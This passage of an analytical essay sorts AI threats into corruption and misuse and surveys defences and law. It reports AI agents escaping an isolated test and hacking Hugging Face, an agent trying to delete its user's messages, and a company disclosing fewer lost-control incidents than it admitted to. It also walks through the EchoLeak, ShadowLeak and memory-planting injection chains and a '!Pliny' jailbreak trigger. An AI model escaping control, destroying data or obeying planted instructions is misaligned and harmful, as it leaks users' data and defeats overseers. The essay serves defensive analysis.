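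The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues also treats removing the safeguards as misuse. It has a separate class for supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a model before it reaches the people who use it, and the charity's case fits in that class.

Even if a developer's licence made the man's private change unauthorised, his copy wouldn't be corrupt in any useful sense, because integrity protects people who rely on a model from changes they don't know about, and he made this change himself. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify it. Another developer might have stricter terms, and breaking them could give that developer a legal claim against him.

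An honest label matters for the same reason. If the man had uploaded the file as a version without safeguards, he would have helped others misuse it, but he would not have deceived the charity. But the label has to cover every change. A model sold to criminals as "uncensored" could also contain a backdoor that sends their files to the seller. The buyers would then be victims of corruption while misusing the same model.

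The charity could have protected itself by checking the developer's signature. It could also have asked the model some harmful questions, because missing refusals, unlike a backdoor, usually show up in an ordinary safety test. That test is worthwhile even for a model from an honest supplier, who may have accidentally weakened the refusals while fine-tuning the model for something else.

### The case for open weights

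Open weights make misuse harder to prevent, but they make some kinds of corruption easier to detect. Outsiders can scan the files for backdoors or look inside the model for signs of a secret loyalty, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot do. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. It also points out that a provider cannot change a copy that someone has already downloaded. For example, nobody at xAI could have added an instruction about South Africa to a model running on a customer's own computers.

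Open models also have practical benefits. A hospital can adapt one to its own work and run it without sending patient records to another company. AISI found open models much cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models that performed similarly. A security team testing its own network would save money, as would an attacker.

Defenders can also use an open model without asking a developer for permission. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 could help people secure their systems. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restricting the best closed models has left defenders worse off, because attackers can now run a nearly equivalent open model without being observed. Anthropic has since expanded access for verified security teams, which partly addresses this complaint, but small organisations may still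 find it easier to download a model than to apply for one.

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can't withdraw the copies or add new safeguards to them, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought. This matters little if the model adds almost nothing to what people can already download, as Wallace and colleagues argued for gpt-oss, but much more if it comes close to the strongest restricted models.

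Delaying the release of such a model would keep many of the benefits. A hospital or a safety researcher loses little by waiting a few months, and defenders could use the time to find and repair flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. A developer that waited longer would lose customers if a rival released a similar model first, so few companies are likely to delay unless their competitors do too.

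## Assistants hijacked by text they read

An attacker can make an AI assistant work for them by hiding instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. This can happen even when nobody has changed the model's weights and the user means no harm. Unlike a user who jailbreaks a model, the attacker may never type anything into the assistant.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

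Suppose an office worker asks an assistant what a supplier's latest email is about. The software joins the operator's system prompt, her question and the text of the email into one sequence of tokens that the model processes as a whole. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give the system prompt and the user more weight than a document, but a cleverly worded email can overcome this tendency.

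Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into the "name" box of a web form, and a carelessly written program would paste that text into the command it sent to the database. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never runs the contents. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, because a useful summary of the email has to depend on what the email says.

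Labelling the source of every sentence would not be enough either, because the assistant would still have to work out whether the worker wants it to act on the instructions in a document. She does if she asks it to follow the steps in a supplier's manual, but if she asks about an email that requests the company's customer list, she wants the assistant to tell her about the request without sending the list.

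### EchoLeak, from email to exposure

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own material, which can include emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal websites, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal that material. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

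The attack had four stages:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for a person, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* explains. The email could also be very long, so that Copilot's search system split it into many pieces and was more likely to retrieve one of them.
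2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions in the email. It picked out sensitive information from the material available to it and put that information into the web address of a link or image.
4. A request for that address carried the information to a server the attacker controlled.

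Cybersecurity Dive reports that Aim Security considers this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim does not have to click anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, but people who use Copilot at work ask it such questions all the time.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that leaked data only if the user clicked a link. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and add what it found to the link in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery. According to Willison (2025), researchers had found similar leaks in about a dozen products by the time of EchoLeak.

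Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025. In a June advisory, it rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything, SecurityWeek reports. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw and that no customers were affected. As the operator of the service, it is in the best position to know, but outsiders cannot check. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it a "real-world" exploit in its title. The description is accurate in that the product was in use, but the only known attack was the researchers' demonstration.

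The flaw's severity is also partly a matter of judgement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database is 7.5.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the tool to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims. A company investigating such an attack would need the provider's records as well as its own, though the malicious email might still be in the mailbox.

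### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident at a company that rented out time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. Customers could also name a file for its debugging information. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote over the billing records.

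A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers for them. Hardy's remedy was to make customers hand over their own permission along with the file name, so the compiler could write a customer's output only where that customer could write.

Copilot was a confused deputy in the EchoLeak attack. The attacker could not read the company's files, but Copilot's permission system let it read any file the employee was entitled to see. Limiting Copilot to those files did not help, because the employee had access to a great deal. The researchers made much the same point as Hardy in a remark that TechRepublic quotes, saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

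Under Hardy's remedy, Copilot would carry out an instruction from an email with only the sender's rights, and a stranger would have none. It is hard to know when to apply this rule, because nobody can reliably trace which sentence led Copilot to act. Copilot received the stranger's instructions mixed in with everything else, whereas the compiler received the customer's file name as a separate item.

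### The part an AI tool played in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation.

Binance published its own account on 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search advert and downloaded a fake copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews, including a video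 call with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company. The coding test at the end contained malware, which the engineer ran on his work computer.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that on 20 October the attackers opened an internal AI tool from the second engineer's computer and used it to break into two more computers. One belonged to the wallet engineer they had first targeted in June and the other to a colleague. Nine days later they logged on to the colleague's computer and ran a malicious script using credentials stolen from the wallet engineer. Five of Binance's wallets then sent out more than 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and the attackers later took other currencies.

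The tool therefore helped the attackers move between computers inside the company. Constantin opens by writing that they used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets", but omits the stolen credentials and the script that gave them that control.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques but does not explain how the tool got them into the other two machines. There are at least three possibilities:

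- They may simply have given it orders as the second engineer. That would be misuse through a stolen login, much like the extortionists' use of a victim's API key.
- They may have planted text that the tool read while working for the other two engineers. That would be prompt injection, but nothing in Binance's account mentions it.
- They may have altered the tool or its standing instructions, which would be corruption.

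Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests that the tool had too much access, though a company would probably rebuild any software that thieves had used.

The tool may have been a confused deputy even without planted text. If the second engineer had no right to run programs on his colleagues' computers but the tool did, the attackers used its permissions in the same way as Hardy's customer. If he already had that right, the tool only saved them some work.

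In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the one new element in the theft was the victim's AI rather than the attacker's. The other steps used established methods, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and Segal says none of them required an AI model. He also calls the theft the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

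Segal is right that this deserves more attention, but it is too early to say how much the AI mattered. Any internal program with the same access, such as ordinary software for managing staff computers, might have been just as useful to the attackers.

### Corruption or misuse?

There is a good case for calling EchoLeak corruption. The employee trusted Copilot, and the attacker turned its output against her. She asked an ordinary question and could not tell that Copilot was also following the attacker's instructions. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues also classes this kind of attack as an integrity violation.

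The attack can be classed as misuse because nobody had changed Copilot. A clean copy given the same question and the same email would have leaked the same data, so Microsoft could not have fixed the problem by restoring the original weights. The attacker used Copilot's normal abilities, searching files and writing links, for a harmful purpose. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity also excludes the attack.

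Whether the email corrupted Copilot depends largely on whether the email counts as part of the system or part of its input. An email that Copilot reads once is more like a request than a change to the model. If it did count as part of the system, the email would be the tampering, and a clean copy would be Copilot without the email, which would have leaked nothing. But any harmful output depends on some input. The extortionist's assistant would not have written his program without his request, and it would be odd to say that the request corrupted the assistant.

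By that reasoning, EchoLeak is closer to misuse, though unusually the user is the victim and someone else is misusing the assistant. An investigator who assumes corruption will inspect the weights and find nothing wrong, while one who assumes misuse may suspect the employee, because the request came from the employee's account.

### When the planted text stays

Many assistants save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. If an instruction injected through an email gets the assistant to save a note, that note can keep affecting its answers after the user deletes the email.

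In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent him what the user typed in later conversations. OpenAI closed the route the app used to send out the data. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that more than 30 companies had tried a milder version, attaching hidden instructions to "Summarise with AI" buttons that told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source.

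A planted memory is a clearer case of corruption than EchoLeak, because the attacker has secretly changed the assistant's standing instructions. It resembles the edit to Grok's system prompt, except that an outsider can make the change and it usually affects only one user. The same assistant with an empty memory would behave normally.

| Question | EchoLeak | A planted memory | Binance's AI tool |
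|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone change? | Nothing in Copilot; the attacker added an email to the material it read | The notes the assistant loads into later conversations | Unknown; Binance says only that the attackers compromised it |
| Who had authority over it? | Microsoft over Copilot and the employer over its data; the sender had none over either | The user, who did not know of the note | Binance; the attackers came in through an engineer's computer |
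| Whom did it deceive or harm? | Nobody, as far as Microsoft knows; in a real attack, the employee and her company | The user | Binance, which has promised to cover its customers' losses |
| Would a clean copy have done the same? | Yes, if it had read the same email | No, if its memory was empty | Unknown |

### Training the model and marking the text

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions by showing them many examples and rewarding the right response. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, with training and filters combined, attacks on a web-browsing agent running Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1% of the time, even though the simulated attacker could adapt and try repeatedly. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the current rate may differ. The company warned that 1% was still a meaningful risk. An attacker who got a malicious page in front of 10,000 such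 agents could expect about 100 successes.

Another defence is to mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tried several kinds of marking, such as putting a special character between the words of a document. The success rate of attacks fell from over 50% to under 2%.

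Those attackers did not adapt to the defence, however. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, against attacks designed to beat each one. In the original evaluations, attackers' success rates were close to zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The EchoLeak researchers had likewise worded their email to get past Microsoft's filter. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

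Developers can also separate trusted and untrusted text outside the model, where the text's wording cannot undo the separation. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the emails and web pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks the rules. If the user asked for a summary, for example, an email could not add a step that sends a file to a stranger.

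CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. That drop seems acceptable for an assistant that handles confidential files. But somebody has to write the rules, and the guarantee covers only the assistant's actions, so a malicious email could still make the summary false.

### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Limiting permissions reduces the damage when an injection succeeds. The dangerous combination, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", is access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them would have stopped the leak, whatever the email contained.

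The route by which data leaks out is often the easiest part of the attack to remove. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links, which is a small inconvenience for users. Finding every route is harder, because an assistant that can load an image, visit a web page or send a message can leak data through any of them.

The South Korean lawyer Lee (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, recommends separating permission to view something from permission to change it, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it. He points out that an assistant that summarises documents does not need access to every customer's records. He also thinks companies should log what an assistant reads and does, and be able to cut it off at once. Checking who has logged in is not enough, because an attacker may be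 using an account and powers that the company granted legitimately. Lee wrote this the day before Binance published its account, but his last point applies well to an AI tool opened from an engineer's hijacked computer.

How well permissions work depends on the assistant's job. An attacker can't reopen a blocked route by rewording the email, but an assistant that must read strangers' emails, search private files and send replies needs all three parts of Willison's trifecta, so permissions can't remove any of them.

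### Asking the user first

The operator of such an assistant can require the user's approval before risky actions. This works only if the user reads and understands the request. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not measure how many attacks users would miss. But someone who approves nearly every request is likely to stop reading them carefully.

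Asking the user for approval would not have helped against EchoLeak unless Microsoft had treated loading an image or opening a link as a risky action. In the 2024 Copilot flaw, the user had to click a link before any data left, but the stolen data in the link was invisible, so the click gave no real protection. A better approval request would name the destination and show exactly what the assistant was about to send. The software around the model would have to generate the request, because a hijacked model could describe a harmful action as harmless.

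## Which defences work against which threat

Whether most defences work depends on who is attacking whom. For example, an approval request can protect an office worker whose assistant has been hijacked, but it won't stop an extortionist who is using the assistant himself, because he would approve every step. The table compares nine defences in four situations: a model that someone has secretly changed, a hosted model that a customer misuses, a private copy whose owner has removed its safeguards, and an assistant that follows instructions planted in what it reads.

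| Defence | Corrupted model | Misused hosted model | Altered private copy | Hijacked assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or hash check | Strong, if the change came after signing | None; the file is genuine | None; the owner made the change himself | None; the attacker changed only what the model read |
| Scan of the weights | Partial; scanners miss some backdoors | None; there is nothing to find | None; the owner knows what he changed | None; the weights are clean |
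| Filters and provenance records for training data | Partial; subtle poison gets through, but records help to trace it | None; the attacker planted no data | None; the owner picks his own data | None; the text arrives after training |
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training | Weak; a backdoor may need only ordinary skills | Partial; the user may supply the missing text | Partial; retraining can restore the knowledge | Weak; the attack needs only ordinary skills |
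| Review of system prompt changes | Strong against prompt edits, unless the boss can overrule the reviewers | None; the user edits no prompt | None; the owner writes the prompt | None; the attacker uses an email or web page instead |
| Trained refusals | Weak; a backdoor can switch them off | Partial; they stop plain requests better than jailbreaks | None; the owner can remove them | Partial; they may stop a blatant order but not a disguised one |
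| Classifiers, account monitoring and bans | Weak; the account holder is a victim | Strong against careless users, weaker against stolen keys | None; the developer sees no requests | Weak; the alarm points to the victim's account |
| Limited permissions | Strong against harmful actions, weak against bad advice | Weak; the user can run the program himself | None; the owner sets the permissions | Strong against harmful actions, weak against false summaries |
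| Checking by another developer's model | Partial; it works if nobody has corrupted both | None; the user would skip it | None; the owner would skip it | Partial; both models may obey the same email |

Almost nothing works against the owner of an altered private copy, because he controls the file, the software around it and its permissions. Limiting permissions helps against both corrupted models and hijacked assistants, because it works even if nobody knows what is wrong. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a wider version called AI control, in which an organisation treats a model as possibly compromised even after it has passed every test. It gives the model narrow tasks, runs it in isolation and keeps monitoring it.

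The security engineer Rescorla (2026) gives similar advice in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, though he worries as much about ordinary errors and planted instructions as about tampering. He suggests planning for an agent as if its model were as malicious as possible. The drawback of limiting an agent's powers is that it becomes less useful.

### Good defences in the wrong place

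A valid signature is as useful to a criminal as to anyone else. The extortionist's assistant would pass every signature check, assuring him that nobody had tampered with it to weaken the encryption in his ransomware. A developer therefore can't resolve a complaint about misuse by proving that its model is authentic.

Refusals can fail on a backdoored model in two ways. The trigger may switch them off, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Or the backdoor may weaken encryption, as in the bookkeeper's assistant. The model then has no reason to refuse, because her request to protect patient records is harmless. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests would also let it through.

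A ban can block the wrong person. In an attack like EchoLeak, the request comes from an innocent employee. Blocking her account would interrupt her work, and the attacker could still email one of her colleagues.

Hash checks are hard to use before a model is finished. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training keeps changing the weights, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the results, but two runs on the same data don't normally produce identical weights. A full record of every step would take a huge amount of storage. For now, a developer has to guard the training data and watch the people who have access to it.

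### Investigating a harmful program

Suppose a payroll company runs an open-weight coding assistant on its own computers. A programmer asks it for a tool that backs up staff records, and the program he gets also sends a copy of the records to an unknown server. A colleague notices before anyone runs the program. The cause could be a corrupted model, a dishonest programmer, a planted instruction or a mistake.

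The easiest check is to compare the hash of the model file and the text of the system prompt with the versions the company approved. A mismatch shows that somebody changed something, though it may only have been an engineer who installed a compressed copy and forgot to record it. Even if everything matches, the approved versions may themselves be harmful. The comparison is worthless if an intruder could edit the approved versions too. The server may also be running a different file from the one the company checked, so Banerjee and Aarne would ideally check the running model through a hardware-enforced channel. In an earlier post, Banerjee writes that he wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to make such checks.

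Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor in the model's weights. Restoring the old prompt would then stop the harmful programs but leave the backdoor in place, and the company might end its investigation without finding it.

Next, the company replays the logged input on a trusted clean copy. The replay has to include everything the assistant received, such as the system prompt, files, saved notes and web search results. If the log left out a web page that contained the attacker's instructions, the replay will look harmless.

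One replay proves little, since the model may answer differently next time. Suppose the hashes did not match, and the company runs the input 200 times on each copy. The running copy adds the secret transfer 46 times, or 23%, so a single run would have had a 77% chance of missing it. The clean copy never adds the transfer, which means its true rate is probably below about 1.5%, so the change very likely explains the harm.

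If the hashes matched, the approved copy and the running copy are the same model, and a replay shows only how typical the harmful answer was. If somebody poisoned the training data, both copies have the same backdoor and write the harmful program, so the company may wrongly blame the input. It needs to compare the model with one that has a different history, such as a version from before the suspect data or a model from another developer. This comparison is still imperfect, because separately trained models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with poisoning.

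The company can also replay the input with a different file removed each time. If removing a file stops the transfer, someone should read that file. A readable instruction to send the records away suggests prompt injection, while a meaningless string suggests a backdoor trigger. But the string could also be an adversarial example, an input designed to make an unaltered model go wrong. Rescorla describes adversarial examples mainly for systems that classify images, and says they often work on other models that do a similar job. A string that misleads several unrelated models is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than one that affects only this model.

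If the model's developer can prove that nobody has altered its stored training data, Banerjee suggests that it could also run the whole dataset back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. This could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. He warns that it would take a lot of computing power, and that the developer may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

Finally, the company looks at who asked for the program and what the assistant had read. If the request included an instruction to make a hidden transfer, this is misuse, but the log shows only which account sent it, and an intruder with the programmer's password could have used that account. If the instruction was in a document the assistant read, somebody probably hijacked the assistant, though a dishonest programmer could have planted the document to make himself look like a victim. Records of who added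 the document, and when, are better evidence than its contents.

| Files and prompt | Replay | Request and material | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Only the running copy writes the transfer | Harmless | Corruption after approval |
| Unchanged | The approved copy writes it, but models with a different history don't | Harmless, except perhaps for an odd string | Corruption in training |
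| Unchanged | Clean copies write it too | The user asked for it | Misuse |
| Unchanged | Clean copies write it only when they read one document | The document orders it | Hijacking |
| Unchanged | Clean copies write it now and then | Harmless | The model's own error |

### Harm that nobody asked for

A model can do harm even when nobody has tampered with it or intended the harm. The payroll assistant may have learned from thousands of honest backup scripts that send files to an outside service, and added a similar script without being asked. Rescorla lists error, hallucination and badly phrased instructions among the causes of such behaviour. He mentions an agent that tried to delete all the messages of its user, a Meta employee who works on safety and alignment. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's agents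 escaped from a supposedly isolated test in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face on their own.

Such cases are neither corruption nor misuse, although a developer who gave an agent too much access may still be to blame. Restoring a clean copy of the model would bring back the same behaviour, and there is no malicious user to ban. Permissions, isolation and monitoring still help. Further training also helps, though Rescorla says developers' attempts to train out unwanted behaviour have had limited success.

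An attacker would want the payroll company to conclude that the model made a mistake, so the company should look for a pattern in where the assistant sends records before accepting that explanation. If the address is different each time and often doesn't exist, the assistant is probably making the addresses up. The company should find out who owns the server if the records always go to the same working one.

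### Which threat deserves more effort?

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention. They want the US government to fund research on it, write voluntary security standards and help companies share intelligence about attacks. Rescorla thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI because they can run open models. He would put more effort into limiting the damage, for example by securing the software that hospitals and power companies depend on and restricting the materials for chemical weapons. The two positions are compatible in principle, and Rescorla also worries about malicious models, but limited money and skilled people make it necessary to prioritize.

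The best reply to Banerjee and Aarne is that few attackers currently have much reason to corrupt a model. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main threats because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. In an earlier post, Banerjee also doubts the story that opens their report, about Chinese intelligence officers. He writes that a backdoor affecting all American code would probably show up in testing, while one triggered by an obscure phrase would reach few victims.

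The best-known large-scale attempt to influence training data, Russia's Pravda network, has also had little demonstrable effect. The network consists of roughly 150 websites with millions of articles aimed at AI companies' web crawlers. Rescorla cites it as an example of poisoning, but Banerjee found no good evidence that it had changed a model through training. In a preliminary study he cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost only on narrow topics with few reliable sources.

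This reply is more convincing for the present than for the future. A hostile state doesn't need to make a profit, and the value of corrupting a model grows as governments and companies hand it more of their work. Methods for detecting corruption will also take years to develop, so waiting for a proven attack would be a poor plan.

Rescorla's position has a different weakness, in that most people who misuse AI are not sophisticated. He himself calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and expects that stricter rules on mainstream platforms could significantly reduce the number of sexual deepfakes. Grok's output fell after X began charging for images, which supports that expectation. Even skilled attackers have to find their own computers and use a somewhat weaker model when a developer shuts them out. Going by AISI's tests, that gives defenders a head start of a few months.

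Blocking one route doesn't always reduce total misuse, however. Rescorla cites research showing that when the deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed, activity moved to other sites and did not fall overall. His argument also holds for biological weapons and espionage, where a few capable people could do most of the damage.

### Why incident counts don't settle it

Known cases of misuse far outnumber known cases of corruption. Anthropic's study alone covered 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking, while the evidence that anyone poisoned DeepSeek's R1 is weak. But misuse often leaves victims who complain and logs that a developer can read, whereas corruption works best when nobody notices it. Banerjee makes this point about sabotage in general. We know about Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, because somebody found it, and the most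 successful operations may be ones that nobody has heard of. Misuse of open-weight models on private computers is also hard to detect, so the counts for both threats are too low by an unknown amount.

Companies also decide much of what the public learns. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

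Researchers might disagree about whether even a known case is corruption or an accident. Banerjee writes that typing "!Pliny" was enough to make Grok 4 drop its safeguards, because its training data included so many X posts with Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks. He calls this a backdoor but sees no evidence that Pliny planted it on purpose.

A threat that causes rare disasters can look negligible for a decade and still deserve half the budget. As a made-up example, suppose misuse leads to 100 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, and there is a 1% chance each year that a corrupted coding model causes $10 billion of damage. Both threats then cost an average of $100 million a year. Over ten years, people would see 1,000 cases of misuse, but there would be a 90% chance (0.99^10) of no disaster from corruption.

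Deliberate tests would be more informative. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence staff try to break into AI companies' infrastructure and that private security firms try to poison leading models. They also suggest that developers plant known malicious samples to see whether their filters catch them. Such tests show how hard an attack is, but not how many people will attempt it. Until there are more results, priorities should depend on the organisation. A company with a popular image tool has more to gain from preventing ordinary misuse, while a defence ministry buying a model for its weapons has more reason to pay for protection against corruption.

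### How California and the EU draw the line

California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

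- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The law limits this to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight.
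- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The law never uses the distinction between corruption and misuse, but its categories roughly follow that distinction. Tampering with weights is corruption, and helping someone build a weapon is usually misuse. Loss of control and deception can happen without a tamperer or a malicious user.

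The definition leaves out a lot of corruption. If a developer finds a backdoor before anyone gets hurt, the clause on weights doesn't apply. On a plain reading, the clause also doesn't cover a secret edit to a system prompt, which doesn't change the weights, or a change to the weights that a chief executive has authorised. Whether it covers poisoned data is less clear, because the attacker changes the weights only through the developer's own training run. Most of the misuse in Anthropic's reports would fall outside the definition too, since stealing data rarely injures anyone or costs $1 billion.

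SB 53's prevention rules do more to address corruption. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by people inside or outside the company. From January 2027, the state will also publish anonymised information about incidents, but the narrow definition of an incident will make these reports a poor measure of either threat. In its case against OpenAI, California alleges violations of its general unfair competition law and asks the court to end a public nuisance, Xinhua reports.

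Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with tampering. It requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, they also need measures against poisoned data or components and against inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements cover outsiders who corrupt a model and probably those who hijack one. They fit poorly when a chief executive orders a secret loyalty built into a model, because she isn't a third party, or when a customer misuses a system through ordinary requests.

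The article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assist in surgery, so it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding assistant. It also isn't in effect yet, because the EU adopted an amending law in July 2026 that postponed the high-risk rules. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

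The same amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also bans nudification tools, which is much more clearly about misuse. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if they intend it to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also break the ban if a system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and they have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

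Under the law's explanatory text, companies must plan for users who get round the safeguards, but only for methods that don't require "significant technical modification". This seems to spare a developer much of the responsibility for a private copy that someone else has retrained. The ban also applies to organisations and professionals who use a system to make such images, even if its safeguards were adequate. It doesn't apply to images a system makes by accident.
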